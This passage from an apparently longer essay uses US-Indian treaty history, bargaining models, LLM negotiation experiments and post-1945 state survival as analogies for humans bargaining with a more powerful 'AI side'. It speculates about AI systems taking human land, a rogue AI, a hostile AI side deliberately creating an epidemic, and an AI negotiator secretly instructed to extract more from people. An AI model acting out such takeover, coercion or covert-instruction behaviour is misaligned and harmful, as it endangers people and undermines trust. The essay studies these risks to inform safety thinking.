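All three players in each group were of the same kind, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a Bayesian agent met two people or two copies of GPT-4o. The Bayesian agent might do even better then, because players who tend to accept poor trades are easier to exploit. The researchers also didn't make any player weaker than the others. The percentages measure a whole group's gain and don't show how its members divided it. The language models date from May 2024, and later ones may demand more, though two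 newer, smaller models that the researchers tried could not reliably propose valid trades.

Some evidence suggests that better models get better deals. In a review of earlier work, Fu and colleagues report that Kwon and others (2024) found GPT-4 and other strong models generally better at negotiating than weaker ones, but still poor at some of the replies a good negotiator would make. Fu and colleagues also cite Affonso (2026), who compared 25 models across many standard games and found large differences between model families. If AI systems vary this much, we can't tell how hard one will bargain just from knowing that it is highly capable.

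The instructions given to an AI model, called the prompt, also affect how it bargains. Sinha and others (2026) found that the language of the prompt changed both the model's opening offers and how the two sides split the gains. Qian and colleagues describe a study by Imas and others in which people wrote the instructions for AI agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated with each other. A person with a badly instructed agent could do much worse than they would have done without one.

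Small changes in a prompt's wording can therefore alter how generous today's models are. GPT-5.4 offered 40 points in response to a single prompt that gave little beyond the rules of the game. The same model might offer people less if a company told it to earn as much as possible, and those people would have no way to know that its instructions had changed.

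## History: treaties and borders after power shifted

The United States and the American Indian nations bargained over most of a continent for more than a century, while power moved steadily towards the United States. The stakes were much higher than in experiments, where power can shift within an hour but the players stand to lose only a few dollars. In a typical treaty, an Indian nation gave up part of its land in return for money, goods and a guarantee that it could keep the rest, which became its *reservation*. Several hundred of these agreements survive, so researchers can compare the terms Indian nations got at different stages and see how long the United States kept its promises.

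### When buying was cheaper than fighting

The United States of the 1780s was poor, had almost no army and feared an invasion from British Canada. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022) argue in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that Indian nations then had the stronger bargaining position. By 1790 the federal government had decided that buying land cost less than seizing it, and Congress banned all purchases of Indian land except by public treaty. Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote in 1792 that an Indian war fought for a few intruders on Indian land would cost taxpayers a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth. He preferred to send soldiers against the intruders.

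According to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, George Washington ordered General Josiah Harmar to remove settlers from land that treaties guaranteed to Indian nations. Harmar evicted them, but others kept coming. By 1786 ten nations and confederacies had formed an alliance, and they told Congress that a land sale would be valid only if they all agreed to it. Like the competing suppliers in Mohseni's model, the nations had to bargain together to keep their leverage. Otherwise, if one nation refused to sell, the buyer could pay its neighbour to sign away the same hunting grounds.

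In 1791 the allied warriors killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle. Three years later a larger and better-trained army beat them, and the commander of a nearby British fort refused to let the retreating warriors in. Origins' *Treaties and Sovereign Performances, from Westphalia to Standing Rock* notes that they signed the Treaty of Greenville the following year, in 1795. They gave up most of Ohio in the treaty.

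Indian nations were also losing the rival powers that had competed for their friendship. After the French left the interior in 1763, according to *Diplomatic and Military Relations, American Indian*, the tribes had few trading partners besides the British, who tried to set the price of furs. Britain largely abandoned its Indian allies after the War of 1812. By 1820 the nations east of the Mississippi had only the United States to deal with.

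### Harsher terms

*U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), by the political scientist Arthur Spirling, compares the text of almost 600 agreements made between 1784 and 1911. Spirling measured how similar the agreements were from the short strings of characters they shared, then found the single scale that best accounted for the differences. He interpreted this scale as harshness because it ran from conciliatory agreements to ones that took a lot of land and resources.

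Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, found that treaty terms became worse for the tribes in the 1820s, and attributes this to the growing power of the United States. The terms changed little in 1871, which historians often treat as a turning point because Congress then took away the president's power to make treaties with tribes. Spirling concludes that specific institutions make little difference to a weak party that faces overwhelming power.

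Spirling's evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The change of 1871 altered which American officials had a say in the agreements but gave Indian nations no new protection, so it can't show how much a court or a veto would have helped them. His scale also measures only the written terms. In 1851 more than 100 California nations signed 18 treaties that left them about 8.5 million acres, but the Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost that land too. One of California's senators explained that the reservations contained gold and that the whole army could not have kept miners off them.

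The law changed in the same years as the treaty terms. In 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that Indian nations could occupy their land but could not sell it to whomever they pleased, and in 1831 it called them "domestic dependent" nations instead of foreign ones. These rulings left Indian nations partly outside the property law that settlers applied to one another. In 1835 a minority of the Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in the south-east. The Cherokee government protested that the treaty was invalid, but the army marched the people west, and about 4,000 died.

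Carlos and colleagues studied when the land in each county of today's United States changed hands, from 1790 to 1871. Even sparse settlement in a neighbouring county made a transfer more likely in the following decade, after they allowed for the number of settlers already in the county itself. The terms for Indian sellers got worse as buyers arrived, whereas in an ordinary market more buyers would have raised the price of the land. Bargaining theory predicts this if the buyers' arrival made the sellers easier to dispossess. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on the terms of these treaties, concluded that the government used its military strength to push down the prices it paid.

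The Independent Institute cites a total of about $800 million paid for Indian land by the twentieth century. That is about 42 cents an acre across the 1.9 billion acres of the United States without Alaska and Hawaii. In 1820 the government set a minimum price of $1.25 an acre for public land sold to settlers.

Many nations had to bargain again over land they had already secured. Carlos and colleagues counted up to five separate land transfers in a single county. In 1855 the Nez Perce, in the north-west, kept about 7.5 million acres by treaty. After prospectors found gold there, a second treaty in 1863 cut the reservation by about nine tenths, and some Nez Perce leaders refused to sign it. This pattern resembles Fearon's model of step-by-step concessions, but the concessions were much larger than one would expect from the model.

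In 2021 the sociologist Justin Farrell and colleagues published an estimate of the total loss in *Science*. They used maps, treaties, tribal records and government data to compare where several hundred nations once lived with the land they hold today. Because territories overlapped, they measured the loss in two ways. The nations lost 98.9% of their land if an acre that three nations used counts three times, and 93.9% if it counts once. About 42% of the nations have no recognised land, and the others hold, on average, 2.6% of their former area. The average nation ended up 239 kilometres from where it started, often on land that is hotter, drier and less likely to have oil and gas beneath it.

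Old maps make borders look more definite than they were, and some nations had already moved before anyone mapped them, so the figures are not accurate to a decimal place. The loss was nearly total by either measure. About 70% of the loss came in the ninety years after the Revolution, when the United States was obtaining most of its land by treaty.

The American economy grew enormously over this period, but the growth did not make up for the Indian nations' shrinking share. Carlos and colleagues report that Indian peoples went from being among the tallest and best off in the world to having some of the lowest incomes and shortest lives in the United States. The new wealth came largely from the land they had lost.

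### Trading, fighting and the army

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why settlers and Indian nations went from mostly making treaties to mostly fighting, when both should have preferred to settle. In their model, each side compares what it would lose by fighting for a piece of land with what it would lose by negotiating over it. If one side gets better weapons, it loses less by fighting, so violence becomes more likely. Clear ownership of the land makes negotiation easier.

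They tested this by comparing the numbers of battles and treaties over time. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, according to a newspaper summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply as treaty-making stopped.

Anderson and McChesney attribute much of this to the standing army. A settler who had to fight for land himself, or with his neighbours in a militia, had good reason to buy it instead. Once professional soldiers did the fighting, eastern taxpayers paid for it, and officers could win promotion. After allowing for population and newly settled land, Anderson and McChesney estimated that the army established during the Mexican War of the 1840s added almost 12 battles a year, and that the build-up before and during the Civil War added about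 25.

How much a conflict hurts a strong side therefore depends on who decides to fight and who bears the losses. By one old estimate, which Access Genealogy reproduces, the Indian wars of the United States killed about 19,000 white people over a century, a small number for a country that had 63 million people by 1890. The Civil War killed at least thirty times as many soldiers in four years.

Some later findings about the army differ. *European Recessions and Native American Conflict* (Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier, 2022) uses monthly data from six western military regions between 1869 and 1890. To test whether immigrants caused fighting, rather than avoiding or following it, the paper uses recessions in Britain, which pushed people to emigrate for reasons unconnected with events in the American West. Immigration combined with railway access raised the probability of conflict by about 46%,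 and the size of the army made no significant difference.

Both findings may be right. By 1869 the United States already had a permanent army that could win, so adding or removing a few thousand soldiers might have mattered little after that. Anderson and McChesney also have to count as "trade" much that nobody would call free exchange. *Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020) objects that relations without open war were also often coercive. A period with many treaties and few battles may be one when the weaker side could see that it would lose.

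### The Black Hills

The Sioux won one of the best treaties of the period. In 1866 the army was building forts along the Bozeman Trail, which ran through Sioux hunting grounds to the Montana goldfields. Sioux, Cheyenne and Arapaho warriors led by Red Cloud and others besieged the forts and killed 81 men in one fight. In the Fort Laramie treaty of 1868, the United States agreed to abandon the forts and guaranteed the Sioux roughly the western half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills. No later sale of this land would be valid unless three quarters of the adult men signed it.

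Red Cloud's victories were only part of the reason for these terms. Del Angel and colleagues note that new railways had made the Bozeman Trail unnecessary, so the army gave up something it hardly needed. The United States would have had to fight an expensive war for land that few settlers wanted.

That changed in 1874, when an army expedition reported gold in the Black Hills. Thousands of prospectors moved in, and in 1875 President Grant quietly stopped using soldiers to keep them out. The government offered to buy the hills for $6 million, and the Sioux refused. It then ordered all Sioux who were hunting off the reservation to report to government offices by the end of January 1876, and went to war with those who stayed away. The Sioux wiped out George Custer's force at the Little Bighorn that June.

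The Sioux were no weaker in battle than in 1868, but they were less able to support themselves. Hunters were destroying the buffalo herds, and many families lived on government rations. In August 1876 Congress voted to stop the rations unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed the agreement, and the treaty required three quarters, but Congress made it law anyway in February 1877.

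The rations had improved life on the reservation, but the United States could withhold them, which was cheaper than using the army. A community that gets its electricity from a grid the other side controls is vulnerable in the same way. Gold had also made the land more valuable, so a war that had not been worth fighting in 1868 was worth fighting in 1876. Humans who kept a desert because an AI side had no use for it would face the same danger if the AI side later found a use for it.

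The Sioux could not sue the United States until Congress gave them permission in 1920. They lost their first case in 1942, and in 1978 Congress allowed a court to rehear it from the beginning. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the government had taken the Black Hills without paying for them. It upheld an award of $17.1 million, the land's estimated value in 1877, plus 5% annual interest.

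The interest was simple, so each year's 5% applied only to the original sum. Over 103 years it added about $88 million, for a total of about $105 million. Compound interest would have brought the total to $2.6 billion. To a government that could invest at 5% in 1877, a payment of $105 million in 1980 was worth about $0.7 million, or 4% of the value of the land. Even if officials had known that the court would rule against them, they would have had little financial reason to keep the treaty.

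The Sioux have refused the money because accepting it would end their claim to the land. It has stayed in a government account and grown to well over $1 billion.

### A treaty that one side can cancel

The government had less to fear from the courts after *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* in 1903. An 1867 treaty had set aside a reservation in what is now Oklahoma for the Kiowa, Comanche and Plains Apache, and it too required three quarters of the adult men to approve any sale. In 1892 federal negotiators claimed to have enough signatures for an agreement to break up the reservation. The tribes said that the translators had misled them and that there were too few signatures anyway. In 1900 Congress passed its own version, which gave each tribal member a plot and more than two million acres to settlers.

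Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, asked the courts to stop it. The Supreme Court held that Congress could override an Indian treaty whenever it chose, that judges should presume Congress had acted in good faith, and that disputes about fraud or missing signatures were for Congress to settle. The clause requiring the tribes' consent had been their main safeguard, and the ruling meant Congress could ignore it.

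Under American law, Congress can also override treaties with foreign countries by passing a later law. But France or Britain can retaliate against a broken treaty with tariffs or warships, while by 1903 the Kiowa had no comparable way to retaliate.

From 1887 to 1934, the United States had a general policy of breaking up reservations into private plots. Over those years, Indian land shrank from about 138 million acres to about 48 million, mostly without war or new treaties. The 1980 ruling on the Black Hills left Congress free to take reservation land but required it to pay.

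### Half the salmon

When Congress stopped making treaties with Native American tribes in 1871, it agreed to honour those already ratified, about 368 according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. This promise had little effect for most of the next century, but the treaties remained part of American law and judges sometimes enforced them.

In 1854 and 1855 the tribes around Puget Sound signed away most of western Washington. They kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" the settlers, who were then few. By the 1960s commercial and sport boats were catching most of the salmon before the fish reached the tribes' rivers, and state officers arrested Indians who fished there out of season. The tribes took less than 5% of the catch.

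Tribal members kept fishing in protest, and in 1970 the federal government sued the state on the tribes' behalf. In February 1974 Judge George Boldt ruled that "in common with" entitled the tribes to catch up to half of the salmon that could safely be harvested. He relied on the rule that judges should read a treaty as its Indian signers would have understood it, and the signers in the 1850s would not have expected newcomers to crowd them out. *Indian Canon Originalism* traces this rule to an 1832 Supreme Court decision.

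Indians made up no more than 1% of the state's population and had no means of hurting the state. The state resisted, and its supreme court forbade officials to comply. Boldt took over management of the fishery himself. The United States Supreme Court upheld most of his ruling in 1979, though it treated half as a maximum and allowed the tribes' share to fall if they needed less for a moderate living. By 1984 the tribes were catching 49% of the fish.

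The tribes' victory is an exception to the bargaining formulas, which give a share of zero to a side that has no chance of winning a fight and can do no damage. The tribes won because a stronger government was willing to enforce a promise on a weaker one. Keeping the promise also took little from the country as a whole. Fishing crews in one state lost heavily, but salmon were a small part of the national economy, much as Earth's sunlight would be a small part of what an AI side could collect from the Sun.

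The passage of time had also reduced how much others had to give up to keep the promise. The tribes got back a share of the fish, but nobody proposed returning Seattle to them. Even when the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress had never abolished the Muscogee (Creek) reservation in eastern Oklahoma, which includes much of Tulsa, other people there kept their homes and businesses. The ruling mainly changed which government could prosecute crimes on the reservation, and Congress could still abolish it.

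### States that stayed on the map

Weak states have done much better than Indian nations since 1945. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 disappeared, 50 of them violently. Nearly all the violent disappearances happened by 1945, at a rate of about one every three years. The main example since then is South Vietnam, which North Vietnam conquered in 1975.

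Before 1945, the states in greatest danger were those between two rivals, as Poland was between Germany and Russia. Each rival feared that the other would take the state first. This is a worrying precedent for humans who hope that two competing AIs would each protect them from the other, because the buffer states Fazal studied usually lost more from the rivalry than they gained.

Fazal attributes the rarity of conquest after 1945 to a norm against it, which the United States promoted and backed with its power. Strong states still invaded weak ones, but they tended to replace the government and leave the borders alone, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. A state can therefore count as surviving in her data even if it lost much of its self-government.

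Others think the destructiveness of war explains more. acoup.blog's *Fireside Friday* (2023) argues that industrial weapons, and then nuclear ones, made conquest do the conqueror more harm than good, and that values changed more slowly than incentives. On this view, Russia invaded Ukraine partly out of an old belief that wars are worth fighting. A norm against conquest might protect humans for as long as AIs upheld it, but if the fear of losses is what prevents conquest, a weak party is safe only until someone can conquer it without heavy losses.

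Neither explanation alone fits every case. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the conquest was quick, required few resources and was potentially very profitable. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out within seven months. The coalition was enforcing the norm, but many of its members also wanted to keep Iraq from controlling Kuwait's oil.

Russia's war on Ukraine is the most serious recent challenge to the pattern. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, invaded the rest of the country in 2022 and declared four more regions Russian that September. Fazal warned that year that conquest might return if Russia succeeded. Ukraine has survived as a state with its own army and its allies' weapons and money, but it has lost control of about a fifth of its territory.

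Ukraine had also made an early settlement. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give them up, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, but none of them promised to fight for it. Russia kept its word for twenty years, then broke it. The warheads might have been less useful to Ukraine than their number suggests, since Moscow controlled the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain control of the weapons. Still, it is an uncomfortable example of a country that permanently gave up leverage in return for a promise.

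Dan Altman, another political scientist, found in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare but seizures of small areas had continued. The attacker takes a piece of land that it hopes the victim will not go to war over. So weak states have been better protected against destruction than against losing territory a little at a time.

### Who kept the terms

| Case | Who enforced the weak side's claim | Against whom | Result |
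|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hills, 1877 | Nobody | The United States | The Sioux lost the land |
| Kiowa reservation, 1903 | Nobody | The United States | Congress broke it up |
| Salmon, 1974 | Federal courts and government | One state | Tribes gained up to half the catch |
| Kuwait, 1991 | A coalition led by the United States | Iraq | Full independence restored |
| Black Hills, 1980 | The Supreme Court | The United States | Money, 103 years late |

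Courts and allies more powerful than the taker restored what the weaker side had lost. Washington State could not defy the federal government for long. When the United States broke a treaty, the only courts available were its own, and the most they awarded was money. Humans might similarly get help from AI institutions against a rogue AI or a single greedy company, but have nobody to turn to if the AI side as a whole wanted their land.

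Shared citizenship helped make the later rulings possible. All American Indians became citizens in 1924, and by the 1960s they could vote, protest and appeal to a public that was already arguing about civil rights. They were too few to win an election on their own, whereas Europe's poor won the vote when they were numerous enough to threaten their rulers. Citizenship had also required great sacrifice at first, since the government offered it to those who accepted private plots and left tribal life.

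Today there are more than 570 federally recognised tribes, and many run their own courts and police. They have kept much more self-government than the law in 1903 gave reason to expect, but only a very small part of their original land.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Both sides in these cases were human. Judge Boldt could imagine what a fisherman in 1855 had understood, and many Americans came to feel ashamed of what their government had done. Settlers and Indians also married, traded and fought in the same armies. If an AI side has no such sympathy, the outcome could be worse than anything in the treaty record. But humans build and train AI systems, so they can try to give them concern for human welfare, and in Mohseni's model they can also halt AI development. Indian nations did not design the settlers and could not stop the settler population from growing.

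Disease made the American case worse than unequal bargaining power alone would have. *Wars With Indian Nations* describes catastrophic losses to European illnesses in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Estimates of the population north of Mexico before contact range from about one million to 18 million, and the 1900 census counted only 237,000 Indians in the United States. Much of this decline happened without any decision by settlers, and it left Indian nations with fewer warriors and farmers when the bargaining began. AI systems carry no germs, so they would not infect humans by accident. But a hostile AI side might be able to create an epidemic on purpose, and it would be immune.

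The United States was also a divided opponent. Settlers broke treaties that presidents wanted to keep, and the Senate rejected agreements that negotiators had signed in good faith. These divisions hurt Indian nations badly in the nineteenth century, but in the twentieth they gave the tribes allies within the stronger side. An AI side made up of copies of one system might keep a bargain more reliably, because it would have no settlers breaking the terms. But humans would have no separate authority within it to appeal to, as tribes could appeal to the federal government against a hostile state.

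The most worrying difference may be how fast power shifts. About forty years passed between the first treaties of the new United States and the harsh terms of the 1820s, and nations further west had longer. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain strength much faster. Courts took more than a century to help the tribes, and humans might have only a few years. But unlike the Indian nations of 1780, humans have the treaty record to show them how such bargains tend to end, and they can study it while AI still depends on their work.
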